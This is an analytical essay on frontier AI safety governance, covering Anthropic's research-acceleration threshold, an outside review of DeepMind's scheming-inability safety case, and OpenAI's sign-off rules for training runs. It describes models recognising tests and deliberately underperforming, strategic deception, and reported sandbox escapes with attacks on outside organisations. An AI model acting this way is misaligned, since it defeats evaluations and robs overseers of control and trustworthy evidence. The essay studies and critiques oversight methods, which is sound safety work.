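Doubling is also a more demanding test than it sounds. In the policy's own example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a ninefold improvement overall. Doubling that rate means an 81-fold (9 × 9) improvement in a year. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three years of normal progress in one. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, similarly estimates that AI would have to speed up researchers' own work by roughly four to nine times before overall progress doubled, because they also need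 computing power for experiments. Her model is simple and she stresses the uncertainty, but if it is even roughly right, a company will be working very differently well before it crosses this threshold.

In its public August report, Anthropic said that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read. In that version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered it more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

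The public sentence was consistent with Anthropic's best guess but omitted the company's low confidence in that guess. Readers needed to know about that low confidence to decide whether the threshold might already have been crossed.

METR published its conclusions on 5 November, after an investigation in which Anthropic gave it the private report and extensive private data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the early warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning is supposed to come before the danger is high.

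Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's main estimate that, on an index combining many benchmarks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Because the interval extends on both sides of 2, it neither shows nor rules out that the pace of progress had at least doubled. Other reasonable choices in the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. METR judged overall that the pace had roughly doubled, but it would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration.

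Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the investigation or see the unredacted report, read the published findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Shortly before that, Anthropic had told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on the models it expected and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

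Anthropic could reach this conclusion without settling the argument about the 1.9, because under its policy it considers expected progress as well as observed progress. This is sensible for an early warning, since a clear measurement could require waiting for several more models. But if the rule had been to act unless a doubling could be ruled out, the company would have acted by mid-August at the latest, when it already described a doubling as plausible in its private report. The choice of default therefore delayed action by about three months, during a period when its models may have been improving twice as fast as before.

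### Evidence that readers cannot see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) gives its highest-level conclusions about risk in full, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help rival developers speed up their own work. This reason deserves some weight, because if the danger is that AI progress becomes too fast, publishing methods that speed it up could add to the danger. The redactions also protect Anthropic's commercial position, and an outsider cannot tell how much each motive contributed.

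METR had negotiated the right to disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, the withheld items included key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Readers therefore know which parts of the argument they must take on trust. They can examine the benchmark trend themselves, but they cannot do the same for the claim that AI caused most of the acceleration.

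How much trust METR deserves depends partly on the terms of its work. Its staff spent eleven weeks with Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, although the company gave them free use of its models. METR disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed that person's work. It also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety, which shows that the company controlled the scope of the work. METR had reached no conclusion about that division, so the withdrawal is little evidence of what the check would have found.

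Listing the missing evidence is much better than omitting it silently, but a list doesn't let anyone else repeat the analysis. Ideally, someone outside the company with the power to act on the findings would see the full version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, endorses a suggestion that the US Congress subpoena it. Giving a regulator a confidential copy would serve the same purpose without helping competitors, provided the regulator could keep it secret and had staff able to understand it.

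### When a better estimate would change the decision

A developer does not always need to know whether a model has crossed. Let p be the probability that it has, L the loss that the safeguards would avert if it has, and C the cost of the safeguards. Applying them is worthwhile when

p × L > C, or equivalently p > C/L.

L is smaller than the total harm because safeguards are never perfect. The break-even probability is C/L, and a more precise estimate of p is useful only if it could move p across that value.

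Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that a company is considering two measures against different harms, each of which would avert a $200 million loss if the model has crossed the capability threshold. Detailed logging of the model's actions costs $10 million, so it breaks even if there is a 5% probability that the model has crossed the threshold. Rebuilding the company's security costs $100 million, so it breaks even at a probability of 50%.

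| Probability of crossing | Expected loss averted by each | Logging ($10 million) | New security ($100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $2 million | No | No |
| 5% | $10 million | Break-even | No |
| 10% | $20 million | Yes | No |
| 30% | $60 million | Yes | No |
| 50% | $100 million | Yes | Break-even |
| 70% | $140 million | Yes | Yes |

If the company's experts disagree about whether the probability is 30% or 70%, the disagreement doesn't affect the decision about logging, because both figures justify it, but it does matter for the security work. Suppose the two figures are equally likely to be right. The average is 50%, and the company expects to lose $100 million whether it pays for the work or accepts the risk. If a study could reveal which figure was right, the company would accept the risk at 30%, with an expected loss of $60 million, and pay $100 million for the work at 70%, for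 an average of $80 million. The study is therefore worth up to $20 million, all of it from improving the security decision.

Similarly, METR's wide range for the acceleration, from 1.3 to 3 times, is a poor basis for an expensive and irreversible measure that makes sense only if the pace of progress has doubled. But it may be good enough to justify keeping better logs or commissioning an outside review. Asking whether the threshold "has been crossed" hides this difference, because it suggests that one answer should determine which safeguards to adopt.

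The rule has a serious weakness when the possible loss is very large. If the loss L is $1 trillion and the safeguards' cost C is $100 million, the break-even probability is 0.01%. Nobody can estimate the probability p of crossing the threshold that precisely, so in practice the developer would apply the safeguards to almost any capable model. The decision would then depend on the estimates of L and C, which are often rougher than the estimate of p.

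### The cost of permanent precaution

Critics can fairly object that a developer who adds safeguards whenever it can't rule out a dangerous capability no longer has a threshold. Since Claude Opus 4 launched, Anthropic has required ASL-3 safeguards for every model of similar or greater general ability. Classifiers that block dangerous biology can also block legitimate work, which is one reason the company vets some users for exemptions. These burdens last as long as the safeguards do, even if the original worry was mistaken.

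Precaution also weakened the message that the thresholds were meant to send. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it explained that it had hoped a crossed threshold would help persuade governments and other companies to act (Anthropic, 2026). Instead, it ended up in a "zone of ambiguity". Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results were not strong evidence that the risk was high. Longer laboratory studies were also ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time the studies finished. Anthropic applied the safeguards anyway, but its uncertainty was a weak argument for asking others to do the same.

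The objection becomes stronger as the safeguards become more demanding. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the original policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before the next level. Such a commitment gives a developer a strong incentive to find that its model has not crossed the threshold. Anthropic now separates its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and says that it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. For automated research, its own plans include ambitious security projects, full logs of critical AI development work and outside review of its risk reports. The company had already launched the security projects by April, according to its policy updates (Anthropic, 2026), so declaring the threshold met in November may have changed less than the announcement suggested. A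 developer can more easily admit that it has crossed a threshold when the admission requires little of it, but the admission then does less to reduce risk.

The precaution of 2025 can still be defended. Anthropic later described the cost of ASL-3 as reasonable, and under the expected-loss rule, a modest probability that the model would help someone build a biological weapon would justify that cost. The threshold has lost meaning mostly because one label covers two different findings. A developer could record "crossed", "cannot rule out" and "ruled out" as separate verdicts, even if the first two lead to the same safeguards. Governments could then see how often developers reach the verdict "crossed".

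It would also help to write down in advance what evidence would end the precaution. Anthropic has a version of this for its smaller models. In expensive trials reserved for models below the frontier, people try to plan an attack with the model's help, and the results help Anthropic decide whether weaker protections are enough. Claude Haiku 4.5, released months after Opus 4, stayed at the lower level of protection. Anthropic no longer runs these trials routinely on its strongest models, so it is unlikely to discover that the precaution was unnecessary for them.

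## Google DeepMind's scheming safety case under outside review

A developer usually has to rule out a dangerous capability by showing that the model fails tests for it. In May 2025, Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind based a safety case on such failures. They argued in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* that models of the time, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that their developers did not intend. Almost a year later, an outside team published a critical review of the argument, *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026).

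### An argument from missing abilities

The top-level claim is that a given model in a given deployment "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". This is an inability argument, so DeepMind did not have to show that the model's goals were good, which would be much harder. The argument has two premises:

- To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and basic situational awareness.
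- The model lacks at least one of these abilities.

Stealth here means a model's ability to get around oversight, and situational awareness means its ability to work out and use relevant facts about its own deployment. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. The threshold of *top human-level* stealth is based on a comparison with employees. According to the paper, ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging their company, so a model under similar oversight would need similar skill to succeed.

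Phuong and colleagues supported the second premise with five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness. In the stealth tests, the model must achieve a covert goal without raising suspicion. Most of the situational awareness tests check whether the model notices that its own settings are holding it back and acts on this. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly enough that they concluded such a model was "almost certainly incapable" of severe harm through scheming. However, in a test of influence over human decisions, models swayed people without detection 35–56% of the time.

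### Six reviewers, one day a week

The six reviewers came from Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce, SaferAI, and City St George's, University of London. Each gave about a day a week for three months. DeepMind clarified the top-level claim beforehand and had a chance to comment on a draft. Otherwise the team worked from public documents and had much less contact with DeepMind than METR has had with Anthropic.

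Stephen Barrett, who led the earlier cyber-misuse study, supervised the work, and Robin Bloomfield helped develop Assurance 2.0, the method the team applied. The reviewers were judging DeepMind's paper by a standard that one of them had helped develop and that DeepMind had not claimed to meet. Some of their complaints are about format and matter less than the rest. The reviewers also set out to show that the system was unsafe, an approach they took from Nancy Leveson to counter the developer's bias.

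Each team member first read the paper alone and wrote down doubts, to avoid influencing the others. The team then checked the scope of the claim, the decision it was meant to support and the logic of each step. To check the logic, two members took one branch each, then criticised each other's work. The team also mapped the system in use as eleven components, including the language model, its memory and tools, the monitors and the human reviewers. According to the team, DeepMind had tested only the language model.

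The reviewers then worked out possible routes to harm, weighed the evidence and searched for counterexamples. Finally, they wrote three "counter-cases", which are structured arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. The counter-cases are not arguments that Gemini would cause harm.

Much of what the team eventually reported was already in the notes from the first reading, especially those of the more experienced members. The reviewers say that if DeepMind had been answering questions throughout, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before spending months on it. That seems the most practical lesson for a company worried about delay, because checking scope and definitions takes little time.

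### Problems in the reasoning

The comparison with employees is the weakest step. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for it, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of assertion. Phuong and colleagues themselves listed reasons why the comparison might fail. Models act faster than people and may get more opportunities to do harm, and companies may supervise them less closely to save money. Phuong and colleagues left these defeaters unresolved and said that the case would hold in the near future anyway. They did not estimate the resulting risk or explain why it was acceptable, so the defeaters do not qualify as residual doubts under Assurance 2.0.

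The reviewers also looked for cases where severe harm occurred under ordinary oversight without exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million.

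These examples weaken the premise, though not all equally. Knight's loss falls short of the reviewers' definition of severe harm, which starts at $1 billion. Both events were accidents, and the people involved were not trying to hide anything. But if one accepted change can do billions of dollars of damage by mistake, a deliberate one could do the same, and its author might not need to stay hidden for long. The review's Société Générale example is closer to scheming, because a trader at the French bank deliberately took unauthorised positions that lost it billions of euros.

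Another problem is that the second premise requires the model to lack only "at least one" of the two abilities. This lets DeepMind be wrong about one ability and still be right overall, but the benefit depends on whether the errors are independent. Suppose there is an 80% chance that the model lacks stealth and an 80% chance that it lacks situational awareness. The chance that it lacks at least one is 96% (1 − 0.2 × 0.2) if the two are independent, but may be no higher than 80% if the same flaw could make both sets of tests misleading. The reviewers would require both abilities to be missing, because the deployment can supply part of what a model lacks. For example, an employee might give it sensitive information that it could not have worked out.

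The paper also mixes an argument about the model's inability with one about the company's oversight. It presents the safety case as an inability argument, but the amount of stealth a model needs depends on how good the oversight is. If a company halved its monitoring, the safety case could fail without any change in the model, and no test of the model would reveal the failure.

### What a failed test proves

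The evidence has a different weakness. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability, because the testers did not draw the ability out, or because it failed on purpose. The more often a capable model would fail the test, the weaker a failure is as evidence that a model lacks the ability.

Suppose an assessor starts with a probability of 0.70 that the model is unable, and assume that an unable model always fails. Let f be the probability that an able model fails. After one failure, the probability that the model is unable is

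0.70 / (0.70 + 0.30 × f).

If f is 0.3, this gives 0.70 / 0.79, or 0.89. If f is 0.8, it gives 0.70 / 0.94, or 0.74. If f is 1, meaning a capable model would always fail, the figure stays at 0.70.

More tests help only if they are independent:

| Chance that an able model fails each test | After 1 failure | After 3 independent failures | After 11 independent failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.89 | 0.99 | Above 0.999 |
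| 0.8 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

DeepMind had eleven tests of situational awareness, but the reviewers found that nine were variations on one pattern and counted about three distinct tests. With weak tests (f = 0.8), eleven tests give 0.96 and three give 0.82. The calculation is simplified, since Gemini 2.5 Pro did not fail every test and the true overlap between tests is unknown, but it shows why the number of tests can be misleading.

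Weak elicitation raises f. Elicitation means getting a model's best performance, for instance through better instructions, better tools and more attempts. A tester who tries once with a poor set-up may see a capable model fail most of the time. A model might also fail because it uses the tools badly or stops too early, even though it understands its situation well.

Evaluation awareness can raise f further. Suppose an able model fails an honest attempt 30% of the time, and with probability s it recognises the test and fails deliberately. Then f = s + (1 − s) × 0.3, which rises from 0.3 when s is zero to 0.8 when s is about 0.71. The safety case is supposed to hold "even if" the model is misaligned, and a misaligned model has a reason to fail deliberately, so an assessor should use the higher figure unless there is evidence against deliberate failure. The problem is worst for tests of situational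 awareness, because the models with the most situational awareness are the best able to recognise the test and hide their ability.

The reviewers chose not to publish numbers like these because they thought the inputs were too subjective and the tests too dependent on one another. They used verbal grades instead. They judged that the results gave "moderate" support to the narrow claim that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not reliably do these particular tasks, and "weak" support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that would matter in deployment. Only two of the five stealth tests meaningfully supported DeepMind's claim, and another two counted slightly against it. The two reviewers who did the weighing said the exercise helped their own thinking, but they did not find its outputs directly useful.

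A developer could estimate f by running the same tests on models known to have the ability, including some that researchers have trained to hide it, and counting how many fail. It could also read the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate failure. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) found 99.98% of that model's reasoning transcripts comprehensible, which makes such a check possible, although the model may not write down everything relevant.

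### Newer models and the same tests

Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, solved three of the eleven situational awareness challenges and one of four stealth challenges. DeepMind described these results as similar to those of the Gemini 2.5 models. Three months later, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) reported that the new model succeeded almost 100% of the time on three situational awareness challenges that no earlier model had solved consistently. Its stealth results were similar to Gemini 3 Pro's. DeepMind judged that the new model was still below the alert threshold, the point at which the company looks more closely, because it performed inconsistently on the other challenges.

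That judgement is hard to reconcile with the logic of inability. If a model that lacks an ability always fails tests of it, reliable success on three tests shows that the model has at least the ability those tests measure. Failures on other tests don't change this, and may only show that those tasks are harder in some unrelated way. Whether this ability amounts to "basic" situational awareness is unclear because the safety case never defined the term. The argument now depends mainly on the model lacking stealth. That can be enough, since only one ability needs to be missing, but most of the apparent safety margin is gone. The successes are also mild evidence against deliberate failure, because a model hiding its awareness would have had reason to fail those three tests too.

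DeepMind applied the original case only to immediate successors within four months, and the three successes came nine months after publication. The reviewers found this limit too informal. They wanted developers to justify the period for which a case holds and to state measurable conditions that would invalidate it. One reason was that developers are always working to improve an AI system's ability to plan and understand its surroundings, because these abilities make it more useful.

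Evidence from outside the original tests supports the same conclusion. *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies* examines what models choose to do, which an inability argument does not address. Gemini models misbehaved in about 2–3% of simulated scenarios, and in up to 8% when the automated auditor was more adversarial. Gemini 3 models showed notably more scheming-related reasoning than Gemini 2.5. They also sometimes correctly recognised that they were in a test, and usually behaved more safely when they did. The misbehaviour rates provide little evidence about severe harm, but the results make it harder to assume that Gemini models cannot tell when they are being tested.

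By October 2026, DeepMind was giving this problem more attention. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) devotes a section of its chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear assessment to evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance. The report also covers AI control, including monitoring and prevention, among its safeguards. Control measures can limit the damage from a model capable of scheming, so they matter more as it becomes harder to show that a model can't scheme.

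### A claim without a matching decision

The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the safety case to approve Gemini 2.5 Pro or had published it only as research. The model's documentation cited the safety case, but the case's top-level claim referred to "model X" and "deployment Y", while the evidence covered particular models in a loosely described internal setting. "Internal" might mean DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs services that billions of people use. The claim also included any severe harm from a misaligned model, although the argument covered only scheming.

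The paper also did not define severe harm. Other DeepMind researchers had written that society should decide which harms count as severe. That principle is reasonable, but a board cannot check a claim against a limit that nobody has set. The reviewers had to define severe harm themselves, as more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from a single incident.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* called its misalignment thresholds "exploratory and intended for illustration only" and set no explicit risk acceptance criteria for them. So no score on the stealth and situational awareness tests would automatically have stopped a release.

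The inability finding still affected how DeepMind judged risk. Outside testers reported that Gemini 3 Pro had "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". DeepMind replied that this was very unlikely to cause severe harm in the real world, because the model was not capable enough at stealth and situational awareness. DeepMind may well have been correct, but it used an exploratory argument with no acceptance criterion to set aside a worrying observation. The argument therefore needed the same scrutiny as a formal safety case.

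Google DeepMind updated its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) to version 3.1 on 17 April 2026, ten days before the date on the review. This version makes stealth and situational awareness a "tracked" capability level. A model reaches that level if, without further safeguards, DeepMind "cannot rule out" that the model's abilities would let it significantly undermine human control. DeepMind must then periodically assess the remaining misalignment risk, including the risk from its own high-risk internal use, and add safeguards if that risk is unacceptable. A model that reaches none of the framework's capability levels counts as an acceptable risk for deployment.

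The new rule ties the tests to a decision, as the reviewers wanted, and its phrase "cannot rule out" puts the burden of proof on the developer. It also makes a false negative more serious, since in 2025 one would have weakened a research paper, but now it could lead to approval without a residual risk assessment.

To address these problems, the review recommends that a safety case state the decision it supports, the model version and deployment it covers, the evidence that would overturn its conclusion and the changes that would invalidate it. Reviewers should form their own view of the weakest point before reading the developer's, and should be able to inspect logs and, ideally, run tests themselves. The review also suggests publishing the case under the company's name instead of its employees' names, because the company takes responsibility for the release and people accept criticism more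 easily when it is not personal.

### Early sketches and established engineering

According to one of the three counter-cases, tests of a finished model cannot justify deployment by themselves. A company must also show how it controls changes to the model, protects its test software from tampering, and keeps commercial pressure from overriding safety staff. Feakins and colleagues, who also complain that AI safety cases start too late, make a broader version of this criticism. They note that supporters justify the method by its use in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. If AI developers borrow the name without the techniques, that history gives no reason to trust the result.

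They give several examples of the gap. In the cyber-misuse template, a claim about novel attacks connects directly to evidence, with no argument for why the evidence supports it. The DeepMind reviewers found the same fault in the scheming case. Other researchers have proposed a separate safety case for the first stage of training, which could hide how decisions at one stage affect the next. Others would turn safety case arguments into fixed standards, although regulators adopted safety cases largely to avoid rigid rules.

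Feakins and colleagues write that, in established practice, a safety case reports on risk management that engineers have already done. The engineers identify the hazards, remove those they can and reduce the others, and a named risk owner decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Without this work, a safety case can become "paper safety", a document used to approve a decision someone has already made.

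The paper's own worked example covers two hazards, deceptive models and help with weapons of mass destruction, and sets out controls during development, at deployment and afterwards. This structure is better, but it does not solve the evidence problem. To illustrate risk reduction, the paper cites work by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, in which a training method cut scheming from over 10% to under 1%. It suggests that a developer might accept what remains as residual risk. But those percentages come from tests, so evaluation awareness could make them too low.

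Early safety cases can be defended as sketches that researchers write to find out what is missing. The critics accept part of this defense. Feakins and colleagues write that building an argument helps its authors identify gaps, and the reviewers say the shortcomings they found reflect the state of the field and are not unique to DeepMind. They also praise DeepMind for stating its argument clearly and releasing its tests. Outsiders needed that openness to show that the oversight premise had so little support. Harsh reviews might discourage other companies from publishing at all.

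The reply is convincing as a defence of research, but not once a company relies on the sketch to judge a real model, as DeepMind did when it discounted Gemini 3 Pro's deception. The reviewers recommend that developers state whether a document is a justification for deployment, a sketch of a method or exploratory research. A board that received the scheming case labelled as a sketch of a method would know that it still needed evidence about oversight before approving anything.

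## OpenAI's sign-off rules and a test of what the signer understands

A developer can ask for a safety case while it is still training a model, well before anyone proposes to release it. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before the company continues any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards success. The guidelines partly address the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late.

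Models can do harm during training and testing, before anyone decides to release them, because they already run code and use tools. Some of OpenAI's models had recently escaped their test environments and attacked other organisations, as The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026) describes. In August, the company paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks while it strengthened its research systems and monitoring, according to a statement reproduced in Constellation Research's *OpenAI*. It also kept its largest planned run on hold.

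### From the written case to the veto

The process starts with a written case from the team that wants to start or continue a run. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a detailed account on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, lists three technical subjects that the case must cover:

- Alignment training. People and automated tools check the training data, and AI agents repair faulty exercises in which a model could score well by cheating. The team also tracks whether the model recognises tests and adjusts its behaviour.
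- Containment. The team secures the sandbox, the isolated environment in which the model works, along with the research systems that host it. It keeps attacking both to find weaknesses, and stores tamper-proof records of what models did.
- Monitoring. Monitors should catch known kinds of misbehaviour, and staff must acknowledge high-priority alerts within a set time. If nobody does, the run pauses automatically.

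The automatic pause is a good rule because it spares a junior engineer from making an unpopular decision in the middle of the night. But the rule is easy to satisfy by acknowledging an alert with a click, without finding its cause, which may take a week.

Once the case exists, another team member looks for holes in the argument, assesses the risk independently, and writes a dissenting report. The training team has to respond to it. Giving a named person the job of disagreeing makes disagreement look less like disloyalty than it does in many companies, where a sceptic has to volunteer and hope that somebody answers.

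Whether that protection is enough depends on what happens to people who seriously disagree. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in their open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that their dismissal from OpenAI has made former colleagues afraid to speak in ways that used to be normal. Wang had co-led the company's safety cases programme. All three have an interest in the dispute and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating, so the letter is weak evidence about why OpenAI dismissed them, but it is better evidence about the mood among safety staff, whom they know well. A dissenter who fears for their job can meet the formal requirement by listing a few minor doubts.

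The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Each of them can veto the run, so the head of safety can stop it alone. This is a large change from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's main policy on catastrophic risks. Under that policy, a Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards for deployment, the leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions.

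Suppose, as an invented example, that each of three reviewers has a 60% chance of noticing a fatal flaw in a case and a 10% chance of wrongly objecting to a sound one. If they judge independently and any one of them can veto a run, they will stop a flawed run 94% of the time (1 − 0.4³), compared with 65% if two must object. But individual vetoes would also block 27% of sound runs (1 − 0.9³), compared with about 3% under majority voting. The extra delays are worth accepting if a missed flaw would do much more harm than a postponed run. The benefit shrinks if all three reviewers rely on the same dissenting report and miss whatever it misses.

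The research leader's veto may also be a weaker check than the others. IT之家's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a report by a Chinese technology site, says that the senior managers responsible for a run, such as heads and vice-presidents of research, must also answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and that their performance reviews should reflect this. A research leader could therefore be reviewing a run they need for their own plans. Personal accountability gives them a reason to be careful, provided the penalty for an unsafe run is at least as real as the penalty for a late one. It may also tempt them to keep the record of doubts short, because recorded doubts look bad after an accident.

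OpenAI would open the finished case to internal oversight bodies, such as the board's Safety and Security Committee, and give auditors enough access to check whether the case's claims are true. If someone discovers a problem after approval that may invalidate the case, such as a new security hole, the company must immediately activate a plan to pause every run that the problem affects. The word "may" means that staff do not have to prove the case wrong before training stops.

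Developers use models to generate training data and grade other models. Under the guidelines, if a model behaves badly, OpenAI should also be able to trace every such use of it and undo the effects. After a serious incident, investigators should look for the cause in the training process. OpenAI should notify affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish the findings when the investigation ends.

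### What is in force, and how much doubt is too much

OpenAI calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. But several related safeguards were already operating before the guidelines appeared, according to *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* by Lehane (2026), the company's chief global affairs officer.

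| Measure | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stronger isolation for frontier research | In place |
| Monitoring of everything the Astra model does and writes in its reasoning | In place |
| An alignment test that Astra must pass before wider use inside the company | In place |
| Dissenting reports, vetoes, accountability and automatic pauses | OpenAI was putting these recommendations into practice |
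| A framework that turns the practices into fixed rules | In preparation |
| Safety cases as rigorous as aviation's | A long-term aim |

The parts that were in place are mostly technical and resemble the sandboxing, alignment tests and monitoring in OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, which followed on 18 November. The rules about who can object and who can refuse were newer, and outsiders have little way to tell how far OpenAI had got with them.

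A bigger gap is that a veto determines who may stop a run but not when they should. The accounts by 卜 and IT之家 mention no acceptance criterion, such as a maximum probability that a model escapes its sandbox during the run. One reviewer could approve a run with a 1 in 100 chance of a serious escape, another could refuse at 1 in 10,000, and both would be following the rules. The strictest reviewer would in effect set the company's standard, which would change whenever that person left.

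Lehane promises that OpenAI will slow or stop when proceeding "would pose an unacceptable safety risk". This does not help without a definition of "unacceptable". OpenAI later proposed that all frontier developers pass shared safety checks before they build more capable systems. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. According to the news summary *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal does not specify the exact threshold or how to pass.

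A company that cannot estimate the chance of an escape to within a factor of a hundred would gain little from a limit of 0.1%, but it could still fix some conditions in advance. For example, it could bar a run from continuing while the dissenter and the training team disagree about whether a model can reach the internet. It could also require each reviewer to write down the largest doubt they accepted and why. Such conditions would let an auditor check some of the reviewers' tolerance for risk, which is otherwise private.

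### Testing the person who signs

A veto is of little use if the person holding it does not understand the safety case. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is getting worse. A good safety case used to be evidence that at least its writers understood the system. Now developers work faster, reviewers have less time, and an AI system can write a coherent case that no human has thought through.

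The paper proposes two documents. The first, the Understanding Basis, is a safety case with extra analysis of whether it helps decision-makers understand enough to decide. As part of this analysis, its writers look for simplifications that are not literally true and ask whether they are true enough. Google DeepMind's comparison of models with employees is one such simplification.

The second document belongs to the person who signs. In a personal understanding statement, the decision-maker claims: "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D, on the basis of UB", where UB is the Understanding Basis. The claim covers four subjects:

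- the safety argument and its evidence
- the system and its surroundings
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- the choice of question, meaning why the company is making this decision instead of some alternative

A signer who overlooks the last subject can make a bad decision despite understanding the other three. For example, an executive might fully understand why one coding agent is safer than another but never ask whether the product needs a coding agent at all.

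For each subject, the decision-maker has to show that they can reason from the evidence to the claim, explain the case in their own words, predict how it would change under different circumstances, challenge it, and say how to revise it. Proposed exercises include defending the case without help from an AI system and finding the mistake in a plausible piece of automated reasoning. Someone who has only read a summary would probably struggle with both.

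Nobody can check everything in a large case, so Barrett and colleagues allow "warranted deference". The signer may rely on a specialist for part of the argument, but must understand that part's role in the argument and give reasons for trusting the specialist. The Nimrod signatories also deferred to others, and having to write down their reasons might have revealed that they had no good ones.

### A robotics company chooses a coding agent

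To try the method, the researchers invented RobotCorp, a company whose robots work alongside people. It wants a frontier AI agent to write code for its products. The researchers consider the danger that a scheming agent might put harmful code into a robot.

RobotCorp could start from Google DeepMind's scheming safety case, but that would cover only one component. The researchers withdrew the support for oversight that RobotCorp's case had inherited from Google DeepMind's. This seems right, since good supervision at Google would be no evidence about RobotCorp's own code reviewers. They also raised three timing problems with a claim that RobotCorp could take the agent out of service. Responding to a detected problem takes time, the agent may become more capable during the period the claim covers, and some of its code may already be in robots that customers own.

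Suppose that RobotCorp's chief engineer has to sign. The questions and answers below are illustrations of the five abilities.

| Ability | Question for the engineer | What a good answer would include |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why would tests of the agent show anything about the robots? | Each step from the agent's behaviour, through code review, to a moving arm |
| Explain | What would you tell someone who works next to the robot? | How bad code could reach it and what would stop it, without jargon |
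| Predict | What happens if the agent doubles the amount of code to review? | Reviewers would miss more, even though the agent had not changed |
| Challenge | How could the case fail although every test result is correct? | Harmful code could lie dormant until long after the tests |
| Revise | What would make you comfortable signing? | Keeping the agent away from code that controls movement, or adding a separate speed limiter |

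An engineer who could answer only the first two questions would know the argument as written but have little idea when to stop believing it. Answering the last question can also change the decision. The researchers found that trying to understand the case led them to alter the system, the safety argument and the decision. A company might, for instance, approve the agent only for less critical work.

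The statement must also contain a register of what the signer does not understand. For each item, the signer records how well they grasp it and whether the decision depends on grasping it. The engineer's register might contain these entries:

| Item | Grasp | Does the decision depend on it? | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the test software stores its results | Its role only | No | Record the gap and continue |
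| How the developer tried to bring out the agent's full ability | Partial | Yes | Ask a specialist, and record why the specialist deserves trust |
| How quickly RobotCorp could replace code in robots already sold | None | Yes | Find out before signing |

A gap in the signer's understanding matters only if it affects the decision. It is then a defeater of the signer's claim to understand, and the signer must resolve it, justify deferring to someone else or decline to decide. A signer who feels uneasy without knowing why should look for an awkward fact that the case has played down. If the unease remains after the search, it is also a defeater.

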